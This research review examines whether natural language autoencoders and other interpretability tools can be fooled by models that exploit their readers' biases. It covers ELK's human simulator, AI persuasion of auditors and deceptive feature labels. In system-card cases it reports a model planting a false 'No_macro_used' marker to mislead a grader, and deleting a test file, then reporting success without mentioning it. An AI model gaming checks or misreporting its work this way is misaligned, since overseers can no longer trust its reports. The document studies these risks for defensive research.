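A result of zero in this calculation means that the chosen explanation is only as good as the average candidate, which may be poor. For example, most claims in the descriptions from Anthropic's NLAs for open models were confabulated, so choosing among them at random would turn out badly. The calculation also assumes that the researcher relies on impressions. An experiment whose outcome depends only on whether the explanation is true would return the researcher to the case where *s* = 0.

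### Learning to say what people would believe

A system can learn people's errors just by learning to predict their judgements. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses an imaginary vault to explain how this could happen.

An AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People look at the forecast and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a plan could lead to a theft in which someone tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. If the predictor forecasts that picture for the right reason, its internal state must reflect the tampering in some form.

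The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases that people understand well enough to label. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* answers by translating what the predictor's internal state represents into human terms. The *human simulator* gives the answer it predicts a person would reach from the video and the plan.

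The first three cases in this example are in the training data, and the fourth comes later.

| What happens in the vault | Is the diamond there? | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens | No | No | No | No |
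| A thief replaces the camera's signal without leaving a trace | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters give the right answer in every training case, so training does not favour the honest one. Adding cases like the fourth would favour the simulator, because people would label them incorrectly. For example, if people were fooled in 5 of 1,000 training cases, the simulator's answers would match all the labels, while the translator's would match only 995.

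The simulator exploits people's errors without any aim of its own, because copying those errors is part of predicting the labels. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a dialogue in which a language model calculates what its questioner is most likely to believe. The model says yes when asked whether it is completely honest, and when asked for a superintelligent insight, it blames everything on the questioner's outgroup, which delights the questioner.

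Christiano and colleagues considered it unclear whether training would produce the simulator or the translator. Translation might be easier to learn, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening, but they wanted a training method that would succeed even in the worst case.

Later proposals had similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. Such a reward may not favour the translator, even though the translator relies on that state, because a simulator could use the state to choose at random among the situations that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting what the state represents.

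Many methods for explaining models avoid the choice between these two reporters because they don't train on human labels. An NLA's main training rewards reconstruction, and Li, Guo and colleagues trained models on the measured effects of experiments. An NLA's warm start is more like the simulator, because it trains the verbalizer to reproduce what another model guessed from the text.

Denamganaï points out that checking whether an NLA's description of an activation is true requires knowing what the activation represents, which is the original problem. For this reason, the experiment with altered descriptions covered only claims that could be checked against the conversation.

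### How well models persuade people

Language models can write text that people find convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

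The AI systems changed opinions more than every group of people. Their advantage was 8.2 points over ordinary online workers, 5.6 over the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers, and 4.6 over elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the AI was still ahead by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and canvassers by 6.6 pence.

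Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so inaccurate claims seem to have helped persuade people too.

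The participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the people who audit AI systems among those a system with harmful aims might try to persuade.

These results support the first premise and part of the third, but they don't show a model identifying and exploiting a reader's particular bias. The researchers told the AI systems to persuade by providing information, and a large number of claims may persuade almost anyone. Evidence on tailored persuasion is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalization had only small effects.

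Interpreters also differ from these participants, who were online volunteers discussing politics for a median of 14 minutes. An auditor can take longer, run experiments and ask colleagues. The AI's advantage was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the topic, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that decline is too slow to help much in an audit that ends in a decision the same week.

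If interpreters respond to the number of claims as the participants did, the names and quotations in an NLA's description will make it more convincing even when those details are wrong. Nobody has tested this with interpreters, but developers could reduce the risk with little effort by limiting the number of claims in each explanation.

### How a model could influence its explanation

A model has more control over its chain of thought and self-explanations, which it writes itself, than over tools that read its activations. The model produces the activations, but a separate component describes them, and the model cannot adapt to that component unless the results affect its training. Training an NLA changes the verbalizer and the reconstructor but not the model under study.

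The results can still affect which model developers release. Suppose they train ten versions of a model, and six of them reason secretly about how to fool graders. An NLA detects this in four of the six. The developers discard those four and release one of the other six versions, two of which have the problem. The risk of releasing a faulty version falls from 60% to 33%, so using the NLA was worthwhile. But the NLA has missed every faulty version that remains. If developers build the next generation from the remaining versions and repeat the process, they will gradually select for problems that their tool can't detect, even if no version knows that the NLA exists.

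A model could deliberately try to influence a tool without such feedback. It would need to know how the tool works, perhaps from published research in its training data, and to control its activations well enough to change the result. A model given ordinary training in concealment would not necessarily be able to do this.

A model could have more influence if developers also used it to write the explanations. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025), in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, found that language models instructed to write misleading feature labels can produce ones that an overseer model fails to flag.

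An NLA's verbalizer is a special case because it starts as a copy of the model it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it may still report honestly when the original model would not, because its training rewards descriptions that cover as much of the activation as possible. This argument is reasonable for the main themes of a description, since omitting one would make the reconstruction noticeably worse. It is much weaker for single claims, which hardly affect the reconstruction. Training would therefore barely discourage a verbalizer from misstating one important fact, though a weak penalty would not by itself lead it to do so.

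### A false marker for a grader

The clearest published hint of a model trying to mislead those who check its work comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card describes a task that the model had to complete without macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway. At the top of its script, it defined a variable called No_macro_used, set it to "True", and never used it.

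The NLA's descriptions mentioned grading, although the model's text did not. According to one description at its tokens, the variable was a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", and according to another, it was there "possibly to cheat detection". Other descriptions referred to what the grader was likely to check.

If these descriptions are right, the model represented a checker, expected it to rely on a superficial sign, and supplied that sign. This would come close to the version of the argument that involves intent, although the model targeted a grader of its work and not an interpreter of its activations.

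These descriptions call for caution because the NLA itself confabulates. Even their general theme could have come from the script, which contains macros below a statement that it has none. Most people who read the script would suspect an attempt to fool a check, and a verbalizer with the same general knowledge as the model could infer this even if the model had not. Karvonen and colleagues found that models could often guess the causes reported in other NLA case studies from a description of the behaviour alone.

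The false variable is better evidence than the descriptions because anyone can read it, but it doesn't show why the model wrote it. If automatic checks during training rewarded scripts with such markers, the model could have learned to add them out of habit, without reasoning about a grader each time. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent awareness of a grader affected what the model wrote. One way to test this would be to suppress that awareness in the activations and check whether the marker disappears.

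In a second case from the system card, Anthropic told the model to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, on the grounds that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion. The instructions had told the model that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass. NLA descriptions of about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, and some mentioned worries about a penalty for deleting tests.

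A sparse autoencoder gave only partial support. It had an active feature related to knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the NLA because the theme appeared at so many tokens, and suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may be correct, but repetition by a single verbalizer is weak evidence. If researchers treat agreement between the two tools as confirmation but blame disagreement on the less readable one, the comparison can't count against the NLA. Anthropic describes such cases as rare.

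### Checks that don't rely on the model's account

Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are for NLAs. Šekrst and Geld argue that NLAs bring back the problem they were supposed to solve, because people again have to trust explanations that nobody has verified. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard NLAs mainly as a convenient source of hypotheses, which researchers should confirm by other means. These positions are compatible if researchers always confirm the hypotheses, but researchers have less reason to do so when a description already sounds right.

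One reply to the worry about exploitation is that many tools don't rely on explanations written by the model. A *probe*, for example, is a simple classifier that checks an activation for one kind of information. It doesn't produce text, so it can't persuade researchers through style or invented details. But somebody has to decide in advance what to look for, and a person still has to interpret the result.

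Dingeto proposes making models easier to check in this way. In a method called RECAP, developers train small probes together with the model so that chosen information stays readable in its activations. They can then check the verbalizer's claims against the probes' results instead of trusting its prose, which Dingeto warns a model could game. In a test on a pretrained model, a probe scored a true claim higher than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. A newly trained verbalizer still conveyed only part of the information. The method also changes the model being explained. It protects only the information that developers chose, so it wouldn't reveal a motive nobody had considered.

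Researchers can also compare several independent methods. In the selection calculation with *s* = 2, suppose the researcher averages the scores from two methods whose appeals are unrelated to each other. The variance of the appeal falls from 4 to 2, and the winner's expected faithfulness rises from 1.12 to 2.51 ÷ √3, or 1.45. The researcher would gain as much by searching ten times as many candidates. But if both methods appeal to the same preference, such as a liking for stories about familiar human motives, averaging changes neither the variance nor the expected faithfulness.

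The most convincing NLA findings were also supported by a different kind of evidence, such as the faulty training data behind the unexpected Russian answers. A shared preference for certain explanations couldn't have produced that data.

The describer can also be a different model, which would not share the original's aims. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use one model to reconstruct the source text from an activation and a separate model, which their training leaves unchanged, to answer questions using only that text. Researchers can read the text to see what the answer relies on. Small describers built from a different model did better than describers built from the model that produced the activations. This is encouraging because Li, Guo and colleagues had found that models were better at explaining models similar to themselves.

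However, the method recovers the text the model was processing, which an auditor often already has. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on auditing with NLAs, calls a related objection "text inversion". A verbalizer may have learned to rewrite the text near an activation, so a correct answer doesn't show that it extracted anything more from the activation. To address this, the paper applies a verbalizer trained on the original model to versions later trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizer wasn't trained on the new behaviour, so it can't have learned to conceal it.

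Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already do something similar, usually starting the NLAs for Claude models from early versions of the model. They report that NLAs seem to work well on later versions, although they did not study this carefully. An early version is less likely to share an aim that the model acquired late in training, but using one doesn't protect against an aim that the early version already had. A different describer also doesn't correct the readers' biases, because most language models learn from similar human writing and tend to choose similar familiar words.

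Lek and colleagues showed with Flow-NLA that changing the reward can also reduce some of the errors. This suggests that many false claims are a side effect of how developers train NLAs. A model's attempts to mislead interpreters would not be the natural explanation for errors that such a change reduces.

### The missing demonstration

None of these studies demonstrates the whole argument in one system. Wen and colleagues rewarded approval of a model's answers, not of explanations of its internals. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, and Lermen and colleagues told theirs to mislead. Mythos Preview had no such instruction, but its marker, if meant for anyone, was meant for a grader rather than an interpreter. No published case appears to show a model that, without being told to, learned its interpreters' biases and used them to distort an explanation of its own computation.

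This absence of observed cases is evidence against such exploitation being already common and easy to detect. It is weaker evidence against successful exploitation, because a successful case would look like a satisfactory explanation. But a claim that no observation could count against is of little use, so researchers need experiments that could show it to be false.

Researchers could test whether a model's explanations exploit readers' biases by planting a reason for a behaviour in the model and confirming that it causes the behaviour. The model would then explain the behaviour to two groups of readers with different known biases, such as one that favours explanations with numbers and one that favours explanations in terms of human motives. If rewarding the model for each group's approval moves its explanations away from the planted reason and towards that group's preferences, while the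 reason itself stays the same, then the model has learned to exploit readers' biases, whether or not it intends to.

Showing that a model exploits its readers' biases intentionally would require different evidence. Researchers would give the model only a description of its readers and a reason to hide something, without instructing it to mislead or training it on the readers' approval. Its explanations would have to change to suit each group's bias, and a separate measurement would have to show that the model still had access to the true reason when it wrote them. If the explanations changed only when the model had something to hide, carelessness or a general tendency to please would not account well for the change.
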